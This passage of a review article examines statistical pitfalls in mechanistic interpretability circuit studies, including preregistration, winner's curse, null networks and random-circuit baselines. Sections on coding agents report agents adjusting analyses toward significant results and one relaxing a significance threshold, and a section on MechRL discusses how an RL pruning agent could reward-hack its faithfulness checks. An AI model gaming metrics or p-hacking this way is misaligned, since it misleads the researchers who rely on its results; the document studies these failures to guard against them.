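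Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research in which errors could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal decision support. By this standard, researchers taking a first look at a circuit in GPT-2 small would not have to preregister, but a company offering a circuit as evidence of safety should.

The most serious objection is that researchers can cheat, or fool themselves, by running everything first and then registering the version that worked. This is easier than in a clinical trial, where the patients' results don't exist when the researchers write the plan, because GPT-2 small and the IOI templates have been public for years. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many versions the researcher tried during development and whether the results influenced the hypotheses. A dishonest researcher can still lie, but the false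 answers will be on record.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stronger solution for studies that use language models to label data, in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher registers the whole procedure and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried beforehand. They tested this on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In 67 cases, a particular prompt and settings produced a false effect in one model, and in 49 of these the effect disappeared in the next model. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

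The success rate is partly due to a low threshold for counting a false effect. On one task, the goal was to identify which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and the effect counted as present if the model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs of days, random guessing would reach 53% in about 31% of attempts. Many of the false effects may therefore have been due to chance, and testing the same model on fresh data would also have exposed them.

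Researchers can use a new model to test a circuit search procedure or a general claim, such as that late layers identify the indirect object. A particular set of edges in GPT-2 small can't be tested this way, because the new model has different edges. The nearest equivalent is to test the circuit on templates that someone else writes after the researcher has registered it.

### Recording every attempt

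A registered plan is only one of many defensible plans, so Vaccaro recommends a multiverse analysis as well, as do Bell and Kampman. Vaccaro shows why that analysis must include every combination tried, using an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, so a researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

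A useful log for a circuit study would have one line for every run, including failures, with the settings, the prompts, the circuit's size and the score. It would also record each time anyone looked at the test set. Readers could then count the candidates and estimate how much selection raised the best score.

AI agents greatly increase the number of attempts. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) observes that they can do analyses in minutes that used to take weeks. For circuits, that would mean more candidates and a larger winner's curse. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people compare versions of a product. Analysts' limited time used to restrict the search for significant results, but it no longer does. One user asked the agent for valid reasons to remove an inconvenient date from the data. The team now audits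 completed sessions for searches across metrics and for exclusions that someone added after seeing the results.

The evidence on how agents behave is mixed. Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which automated research systems often adjusted their analyses to get significant results without being asked. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents were told to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, which is within the range of chance. The first agent was more flexible in its conclusions, and in one run it relaxed the threshold for significance. A circuit study that uses agents should therefore also fix in advance the rule for turning a score into a verbal claim.

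These studies cover statistical analyses, not circuits, but some of the remedies carry over. *Inference after coding agents* reruns the agent on subsamples of the data to estimate how strongly it favours analyses that look good, then corrects the final result. It warns that an agent's own caution gives no statistical guarantee. A researcher could rerun an agent's whole circuit search in the same way. Software can also log every run and keep the test prompts where the agent can't read them.

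### Audits by other researchers

Plans and logs help only if somebody checks them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that peer review is not enough. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how the same kind of network performs a mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right, but that the papers' methods made them impossible to compare.

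Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that are too small for a paper. These results are now scattered across forums and private messages. For example, a researcher retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but reported this in a comment on a blog post. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be wrong. Over time, the community would turn its experience into guidelines for auditors.

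They want papers to report at least the interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code, in a form that lets an auditor recompute the results. They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors check the prompts, confirm that the corrupted versions change the model's answer, and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. Then they replace the study's metric, the probability of the label "urgent", with the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent". Several supposedly important components now have little effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the study's claim.

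Reproducing the published numbers would not have revealed this problem. But a disagreement between two metrics doesn't by itself show which one is right. Auditors who try many metrics could find one that makes almost any circuit look bad, so they too should commit to their tests in advance.

Lan and colleagues present their guidelines as a starting point and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their platform depends on active users, whom they have not yet recruited. They also do not settle who would govern the guidelines or how audits could keep up with the largest models.

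## Comparing with random circuits, untrained models and known answers

Fresh prompts give a fair estimate of a chosen circuit's score, but they don't show whether the score is surprising. A score of 0.85 means little if most circuits of the same size reach it, or if the same search would reach it in a network that never learned the task. Researchers therefore need to run the same test on a null, a circuit or network without the relevant mechanism.

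Comparing a circuit with random ones can change how impressive its score looks. In particle physics, a jet tagger is a model that identifies which kind of particle produced a jet, the spray of debris from a collision. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found a circuit of six of a tagger's 16 attention heads, with an AUC of 0.953. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and eight of the 200 tested scored at least as high as the circuit. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would match or beat it.

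The paper concedes that the circuit isn't uniquely good, but argues that it is also valuable because it has a clear interpretation, which random sets generally lack. That may be right, but someone would have to study the eight rival sets just as closely to be sure.

### Five tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues developed five statistical tests that compare a circuit with the full model or with random circuits. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%.

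| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model on 40–60% of prompts | The two don't perform equally well |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | The rest still carries information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing this edge matters more than removing a useless edge, over 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary |
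| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | It is more faithful than at least 90% |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at most 90% of the time | It does more damage at least 90% of the time |

Rejecting the null hypothesis counts against the circuit in the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality, because there the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit. In the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, so rejecting it counts in the circuit's favour.

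The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outperforms the model, but not by how much. A circuit fails if its logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt, but passes if its logit difference is far above the model's on half the prompts and far below on the rest.

The independence test checks whether prompts that are easy for the full model also tend to be easy after the circuit is removed. It measures the strength of this relationship, then shuffles the model's scores between prompts many times to estimate how often chance alone produces one as strong.

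Testing whether a circuit is minimal requires examples of useless edges, but nobody knows which edges in a real circuit are useless. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from input to output, which they assume the circuit doesn't need. They remove one of the new edges and record how much the circuit's performance changes, repeating this 10,000 times for the larger circuits. They then compare these changes with the effect of removing each of the circuit's own edges. To limit false alarms from testing hundreds of edges, they divide the 5% significance level by the number of edges tested.

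The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity compare a circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths until it reaches the required size. To pass at the 90% level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits from Tracr models, whose weights are compiled from a program, and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

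| Circuit | Beats the model on | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, share of "x" | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a list | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% of prompts | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The Tracr circuits perform identically to their models by design. Neither ever outperforms the other, so the equivalence test can't be applied and the circuits pass by definition. The paper's main results count the documentation circuit as minimal, but according to its appendix, fewer than half of that circuit's edges differ significantly from useless ones.

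The IOI and later-year circuits fail all three idealised tests, yet both are significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size would lack roughly a hundred of the 1,041 edges that Conmy and colleagues count in the IOI circuit. If some of the missing edges are crucial, even a mediocre circuit could be more faithful. The documentation and induction circuits are more faithful than random circuits of up to about 30% of the model's size.

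All four circuits from trained transformers pass the partial necessity test when the random circuits come from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit fails when they can come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and the later-year task, removing the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model, which should be impossible if damage measures only lost information. This happened when the substituted signals came from matched corrupted prompts, but not under zero ablation. This is probably because a fully ablated model answers the corrupted prompt, whereas a mixture of clean and corrupted signals can push the output further away. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

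They also removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or 50% of the later-year circuit's, reduced faithfulness only a little. So the published circuits contain real structure, but also many edges that a reader could wrongly take for part of the mechanism.

A circuit passes the idealised tests if the data reveal no flaw. Flaws are easier to miss with few data, so a researcher could make a circuit look better by testing it on fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real flaws. They also kept each circuit's original experimental setup, although other setups can give very different results. They warn that people could misuse the tests by trying variations until a circuit passes.

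Later studies have used and extended these tests. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that its IOI circuits are more faithful than 80% of random circuits up to about 60% of the model's size. It repeated the random sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, the sample is too small to support this claim. A circuit that beats only 80% of random circuits would still beat all ten in a sample about 11% of the time, and the sample would need at least 14 circuits to bring the chance of beating them all below 5%.

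Testing one edge at a time can miss a smaller group of edges that would suffice. To address this, Senthil Kumar trained models further so that a behaviour depended on fewer edges, then tested all 5,952 subsets of the 19 resulting circuits that were small enough for this. The study also used a null for both the edges and the explanation. In IOI, swapping the signal of the S-Inhibition Heads between two prompts should flip the model's answer. This worked in 93% of pairs for the new circuit, 3% for a random set of the same size, and none for a deliberately false hypothesis about what the signal means.

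### Giving the null the same search

Each random circuit in these tests is a single draw, whereas a published circuit is usually the winner of a search. Suppose a circuit counts as special if it scores above 95% of random circuits. One random circuit passes 5% of the time. But if a researcher draws *n* independent random circuits and keeps the best,

chance that the best one passes = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 23% for five circuits, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. In the jet tagger, where 4% of random sets matched the circuit, the best of 20 random sets would match it about 56% of the time.

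With 20 independent candidates, a researcher could correct for this by raising the cut-off from the 95th percentile to the 99.74th. This doesn't work for a discovery algorithm, because it considers a vast number of overlapping circuits and nobody knows how many independent candidates they are equivalent to. It is simpler to apply the same search to the null.

Some studies partly account for selection by choosing the best of several controls. Punzo and colleagues, who studied how models distinguish living from non-living things, compared removing their top-ranked circuit with removing the best of their control sets. Across the four models, faithfulness was 0.01 to 0.06 after removing the circuit and 0.58 to 0.76 after removing the best control. This gap is much more convincing than a similar gap to an average control would be, but choosing among a few controls is still a much smaller search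 than circuit discovery.

### The dead salmon

A famous neuroscience study shows how a search can find apparent results in noise. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain voxels that seemed to respond. The analysis tested so many voxels that some passed by chance, and it did not correct for this.

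*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It cites studies in which several kinds of interpretability method, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative, such as a randomised copy of the network. For circuits, the procedure works like this:

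1. Create B null networks that keep the architecture of the real one but lack its learned mechanism.
2. Run the entire pipeline on each null network, with the same prompts, discovery methods, circuit sizes and rule for choosing the winner.
3. Record the score of each null network's winning circuit.
4. Compare these scores with the real winner's score:

p-value = (1 + number of null winners that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

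If three of 99 null networks produce a winner as good as the real one, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. With 20 null networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. Even when the p-value is low, the search can account for most of the score, as it does if the real winner scores 0.90 and the null winners average 0.70.

The compute needed for null searches depends on the discovery method. EAP-IG ranks all edges in a few passes, so 20 null searches take little compute. In *MechRL*'s comparison, ACDC needed 11,918 runs of GPT-2 small to find one IOI circuit, so 20 null searches would take about 240,000 runs.

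Researchers also have to decide what a circuit in a null network should be faithful to. Matching the null network's own output can be an uninformative test, because a random network's output barely differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Even an empty circuit then matches it closely, and a normalised score divides by almost zero. A better test is whether the search can find a circuit in the null network that reproduces the trained model's behaviour.

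Another null keeps the trained network but makes the task meaningless, for instance by randomly choosing which name counts as correct in each IOI prompt. This shows how well a search can fit arbitrary labels. The test works with the logit difference but not with the KL divergence, which doesn't use labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested its proposal on probes, not circuits. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal signals. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing. But none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it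 is already in the input and survives random processing. If researchers had compared the probes only with guessing, they would have credited all of it to BERT's training.

### Searching networks that never learned the task

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues shuffled parts of the weights within each layer of a small two-layer transformer that can do induction. This destroyed the behaviour but preserved general properties such as the average size of the signals. They then searched the shuffled network for a circuit whose output matched the original network's. Since the shuffled network can't do induction, a search that succeeds there is likely to return spurious components in ordinary use too.

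Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, a mask-learning method called subnetwork probing, and a method that ranks heads by gradients. All three matched the original output much better in the trained network than in the shuffled one, so they respond to something the network learned. But under zero ablation, subnetwork probing and the gradient method also made progress in matching the shuffled network's output. When signals from corrupted prompts were used instead of zeros, only subnetwork probing did, and to a lesser extent. Conmy and colleagues conclude that subnetwork probing and the gradient method are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. This fits the earlier concern about mask learning.

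In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) measured how well such a search can score by itself. They searched BERT for a subset of weights that could do a language task, while training a small output layer. They then repeated the search with BERT's main layers randomised, and again with its word vectors randomised as well. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | Trained | Layers randomised | Everything randomised |
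|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical links between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Parts of speech have the highest score in the trained model, but 87.5 of the 93.4 points don't require trained layers. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so the word alone is often enough to identify its part of speech. The lower score on grammatical links is better evidence that the layers learned something, because randomising the layers lowers that score by 33 points.

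The subsets were also concentrated in particular layers in the trained model but spread evenly in the randomised one, so a claim about location can be tested against its own null. *Break It Down* (2023), a study of whether networks divide tasks into separate parts, also reran its mask training on random networks, because if the result were the same there, its subnetworks would not be evidence of what the original model had learned.

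Similar experiments on other interpretability methods have had mixed results. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's signals into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose random starting directions could change only slightly in training. The restricted versions reconstructed the layer's signals about as well, and sometimes better. In contrast, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in untrained copies of three models and found none in two and 11 in the third. Finding so few makes the features found in the trained models more credible.

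Testing on fresh prompts alone can confirm a mechanism that the network never learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) trained maps that link a network's internal signals to the steps of a proposed algorithm. When the maps could be arbitrarily complex, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly even in randomly initialised networks, including on IOI, and the fit carried over to unseen data. A held-out test would therefore miss the problem, but comparing with untrained networks reveals it. Circuits may be less vulnerable, because choosing edges allows far less flexibility than training these maps.

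### Networks whose circuits are known

Testing a method against a null shows whether it finds circuits where none exist. Researchers also test whether it finds the right circuit when one does exist, using networks whose circuits are known in advance.

Tracr models provide the most certain known answers because a person wrote the program each one runs. ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly under zero ablation, although which edges belong in one of them depends on the ablation. But Tracr models differ greatly from ordinary ones. Each performs a single task, with no irrelevant behaviour to filter out, while GPT-2 small uses the same components for many tasks and has backup heads. InterpBench, the collection of small transformers that Geng and colleagues used, is more realistic because gradient descent sets the weights, as in ordinary training. An additional objective makes each model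 follow a chosen circuit. But these models are still tiny and perform only one task each.

A method that fails on such simple networks is unlikely to work on GPT-2 small, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will work on an ordinary model. Geng and colleagues found that even in these networks, a high score doesn't guarantee the right circuit.

Researchers can also build a network to test for one weakness. Conmy and colleagues made a tiny transformer with an OR gate, in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. Both heads belong in the circuit, but none of the three methods they tested found both. ACDC removed the first head because the second could produce the output alone, and then had to keep the second. The gradient method found neither head, because when both are active, a small change in either has no effect. Subnetwork probing found one head and several irrelevant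 nodes. A faithfulness score would not have revealed ACDC's mistake, since its circuit gives the right output.

The correct answer is less certain for circuits that people found by hand in ordinary models. Conmy and colleagues note that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones, so an algorithm isn't always wrong when its result differs from one of them.

Known answers are also useful when a study reports no difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concluded that rare and common words use the same copying mechanism, although their circuits look different. This would be unconvincing if its tests could not detect two mechanisms even when they existed. The study therefore trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two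 behaviors relied on different components. The study's usual search and tests correctly found different circuits with different functions in these six models. The main experiment could still have missed small differences, since the smallest accuracy gap it could reliably detect was about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

### Checking an agent for reward hacking

*MechRL* (2026) applied several of these checks to a method that optimises faithfulness directly. It trained a reinforcement learning agent to cut edges from GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 most promising of about 32,000 edges, and the agent then removes edges until it decides to stop. Its faithfulness score is

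*f* = 1 − (KL divergence of the circuit) / (KL divergence with every edge cut)

so a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. After each cut, the agent's reward is the change in

*w* · (1 − edges kept / 3,000) − λ · (shortfall of *f* below its target)

The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a large penalty that applies only when the circuit isn't faithful enough.

An agent with such a reward may learn to score well in a way its designer didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. The study therefore made three checks. The *necessity* check removes the circuit from the model, which should bring *f* close to 0. The *specificity* check replaces the circuit with a random one of the same size, which should also score about 0. The *known-circuit recovery* check counts how many of the components identified by earlier researchers appear in the circuit. The table shows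 the results for seven behaviours that the agent had not seen in training.

| Behaviour | Edges | *f* after removing the circuit | *f* of random circuit | Known components found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogisms | 1,175 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 5 of 5 |
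| Syllogisms with opposites | 779 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 9 of 9 |
| Country to capital | 753 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Multiple choice | 819 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |

These results look excellent, but each check would let some gamed circuits through.

The necessity check would detect a circuit that omits an independent second route to the answer, but it wouldn't detect irrelevant edges. Removing a circuit with a few crucial edges and hundreds of useless ones would still destroy the behaviour. The agent's circuits probably do contain many unnecessary edges. After additional training on pronouns, the agent returned a 390-edge circuit with an *f* of 0.995, while ACDC reached 0.94 with 67 edges. Shi and colleagues found that removing a circuit can do more harm than ablating the whole model, which is another reason not to rely on this check.

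The specificity check shows that a circuit's size alone doesn't produce its score. But the random circuit is chosen without a search, while the agent's circuit comes from two. If the random circuit for pronouns is drawn from the whole graph, its 628 edges would include, on average, only one or two of the 67 that ACDC found. Almost any search would beat this, including one that exploits the test. *MechRL* also compares the agent's circuit with a harder baseline that has the same number of edges, chosen by EAP-IG's ranking. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. This shows that the agent improves on the ranking, but an agent that exploits the test would also do so.

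Known-circuit recovery is the only check that doesn't depend on the faithfulness score. The agent's circuits recovered 42 of 44 components, but random circuits could do almost as well because the circuits are so large. Each attention head in GPT-2 small is at one end of 412 to 434 of the model's 32,491 edges. If a head counts as found when any of its edges is in the circuit, a random set of 480 edges would include any given head more than 99% of the time. Recovery therefore needs its own random baseline, or a stricter measure that compares edges and also penalises irrelevant ones.

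Selection may also have raised the faithfulness scores. The agent makes sixteen attempts at each behaviour and keeps the most faithful circuit, and the study generated only twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour. Unless the final score comes from prompts that weren't used to choose the circuit, it is biased upward by the winner's curse, because picking the highest score favours circuits that scored well by chance.

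A matched null would address several of these concerns. Researchers could shuffle GPT-2 small's weights, run EAP-IG and the trained agent on the result, keep the best of sixteen attempts and measure how closely it reproduces the original model's behaviour. Each search takes about 2,500 runs of the model, so testing 20 null networks would take about 50,000. *MechRL* used 600,000 to train the agent. The test would show what the agent's search can achieve when there is no mechanism to find. The comparison would still slightly favour the real network, because the agent learned to prune on it. Removing this advantage would require training a new agent for every null network.

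## What a high score does not show about the mechanism

A circuit that beats a matched null probably reflects something the model learned, but it may not be the mechanism the model uses. Researchers often treat one high faithfulness score as support for several claims, but it directly supports only the weakest. Lin and Liu audited a selection of interpretability papers and found that researchers repeatedly present faithfulness and similar scores as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires.

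### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| This circuit suffices | It reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts when everything outside it is ablated |
| The model needs it | Removing it from the intact model destroys the behaviour, and removing comparable circuits does not |
| No other circuit would do | A serious search for alternatives fails, or a proof rules them all out |
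| It runs this algorithm | Changing an intermediate step inside the circuit changes the output as the algorithm predicts |

A faithfulness score measures only whether a circuit is sufficient for the model's behavior under the chosen ablation. Other claims about the circuit, such as that it is necessary, can still be false. In Wang and colleagues' example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, neither is necessary because either one is sufficient.

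The claim that no other circuit would do can't be true of most circuits, because adding a useless edge to a working circuit gives another working circuit. A more sensible version is that every working circuit contains certain edges. If so, the model needs each of those edges, because removing one leaves a circuit that lacks it, which fails. But the model can also need parts that some working circuits lack. In the toy example from Niels and Iván, removing the node that outputs −1 from the model spoils the result, yet node A alone is a working circuit.

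A claim about the algorithm a network uses covers what its parts compute as well as which parts matter. Researchers often define such a claim through causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* explains that this requires a map from every state of the network to a state of the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, proposes a related test that switches between the network and the algorithm during a calculation. For example, the network computes the first steps, and the algorithm finishes from a translation of the network's state. If the interpretation is valid, switching should not change the result. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural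 Networks* (2026), causal abstraction is necessary for a valid interpretation but needs other theory to complement it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests make explanations of neural networks identifiable. By training very small networks, they could list the candidate explanations instead of searching for a good one.

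Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways. The circuit-first approach works as follows:

1. List every possible circuit, run each one with the rest of the network deleted, and keep those that always give the right answer.
2. In each remaining circuit, try to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations.

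The algorithm-first approach starts from a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both". Researchers look for groups of neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate results, then test them by swapping in their values from another input. The match is perfect if every swap changes the output as the formula predicts.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron takes binary inputs A and B and outputs A + B, so its values for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If everything above 0 counts as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If only 2 counts as "true", it is an AND gate. The test rejects an interpretation if later results don't follow from it. For example, if the network computes XOR and the only other neuron in the layer is an AND gate, the first must be an OR gate, because XOR can't be worked out from two copies of AND. With more neurons, several interpretations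 can pass the test.

Méloux and colleagues found the following in one XOR network:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Valid interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit-first explanations in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches between two formulas and groups of neurons | 159 |

Only two of the 56 XOR formulas possible with up to three levels of gates were tested, and both matched the network perfectly. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more data would hardly help to choose between these explanations.

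The totals exaggerate the number of serious rivals. Adding one harmless edge to a circuit makes it count as a new one. A circuit also has zero error if its answers are right, even if its exact outputs differ from the network's. But two formulas that compute XOR by different steps are real rivals, and the swap test could not distinguish them.

The number of explanations also grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the counts for small single-task networks may not be a good guide to them.

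Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. However, circuits built this way would be far from sparse.

### Many circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined the same problem in pretrained language models, using a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the correct continuation is the target. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mixture. The study ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

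Circuits from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands, which made them look specialised. The difference was small in the largest model, where the average Jaccard overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so repeating the search changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the words did.

To test what the differing edges did, the study started from a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this core had an accuracy of 0.12. Adding the edges found in just one band raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others. Instead adding the edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and a full circuit. So the edges found in just one band helped across bands, and other edges could replace them.

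Testing whole components, which keeps all of their outgoing edges, would have hidden this. Keeping those edges raised the core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and from 0.12 to about 0.97 in the largest. A researcher who used this test would conclude that the core suffices, when it needs many connections it doesn't contain. A component-level score can support the claim that certain heads and MLP layers suffice, but not the claim that a particular set of edges does.

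Some evidence also suggests that the circuits share an algorithm. In the largest model, 25 heads attend to the word to be copied, which is the usual pattern for this task, and all 25 had edges in the core. The study also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped stream at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because late in the model the stream may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

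The same kind of transfer test can also indicate separate mechanisms, as it did for some task variants in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Low overlap between circuits is not enough to tell whether they share a mechanism.

### Two IOI circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits. They used mask learning with zero ablation and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. In GPT-2 small, they found two IOI circuits that each gave the right name every time. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they share 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

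Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times without the penalty. The circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. With the penalty, the number of shared edges fell to 11. They conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core.

This conclusion is too strong, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The circuits also depend heavily on the 11 edges they share, despite their low overall overlap. Those 11 edges alone got more than 90% of prompts right, and just three of them got 86.7% right. Removing those three from the circuits cut their average accuracy to 52%, and when the researchers banned the three edges from the search, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

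Chen and colleagues reply that if the two orders of names are treated as separate tasks, the search finds good circuits without the three edges. But these circuits may solve an easier problem. When the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name, without working out which name is repeated.

The three-edge circuit also shows how little sufficiency reveals about the algorithm. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output. In the original IOI study, this head is a Negative Name Mover. In the three-edge circuit it has no query or key input, so it can't pick out a name and must average over all positions. If it still lowers the logits of the names it reads, it will lower the wrong name's logit more, because that name occurs twice. The circuit probably gets the right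 answer this way, even though the same head lowers the right answer's logit in the full model.

The two studies define a shared core differently, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether circuits have one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts edges that appear in at least three of five conditions, while Chen and colleagues require an edge to appear in all 20 runs. Under a similarly strict rule, the core in the largest copying model had an accuracy of only 0.12. Both studies found circuits that differ in most of their edges and still do the task.

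### Different neurons, same change of answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) tested groups of 12 MLP neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

Each question required two steps, as in "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations while the model answered the simpler question of which country the tower is in, then inserted them while it answered the full question. If the neurons carry the intermediate result, the answer should change from "Paris" to "France". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the insertion made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Using twelve random neurons instead never had this effect.

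Usually a few of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's margin for the right answer was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger margins after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory.

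Showing that a model needs certain neurons does not show what information they carry. In another experiment, on a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital, and the comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this.

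### What a finite experiment can settle

The third claim is hard to establish because it covers every alternative. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) works out how much evidence such claims need. The paper tests sets of attention heads by swapping the heads' outputs at the last token between two prompts. A set succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. This test is easier to pass than one that runs a circuit alone, because the rest of the model still works normally.

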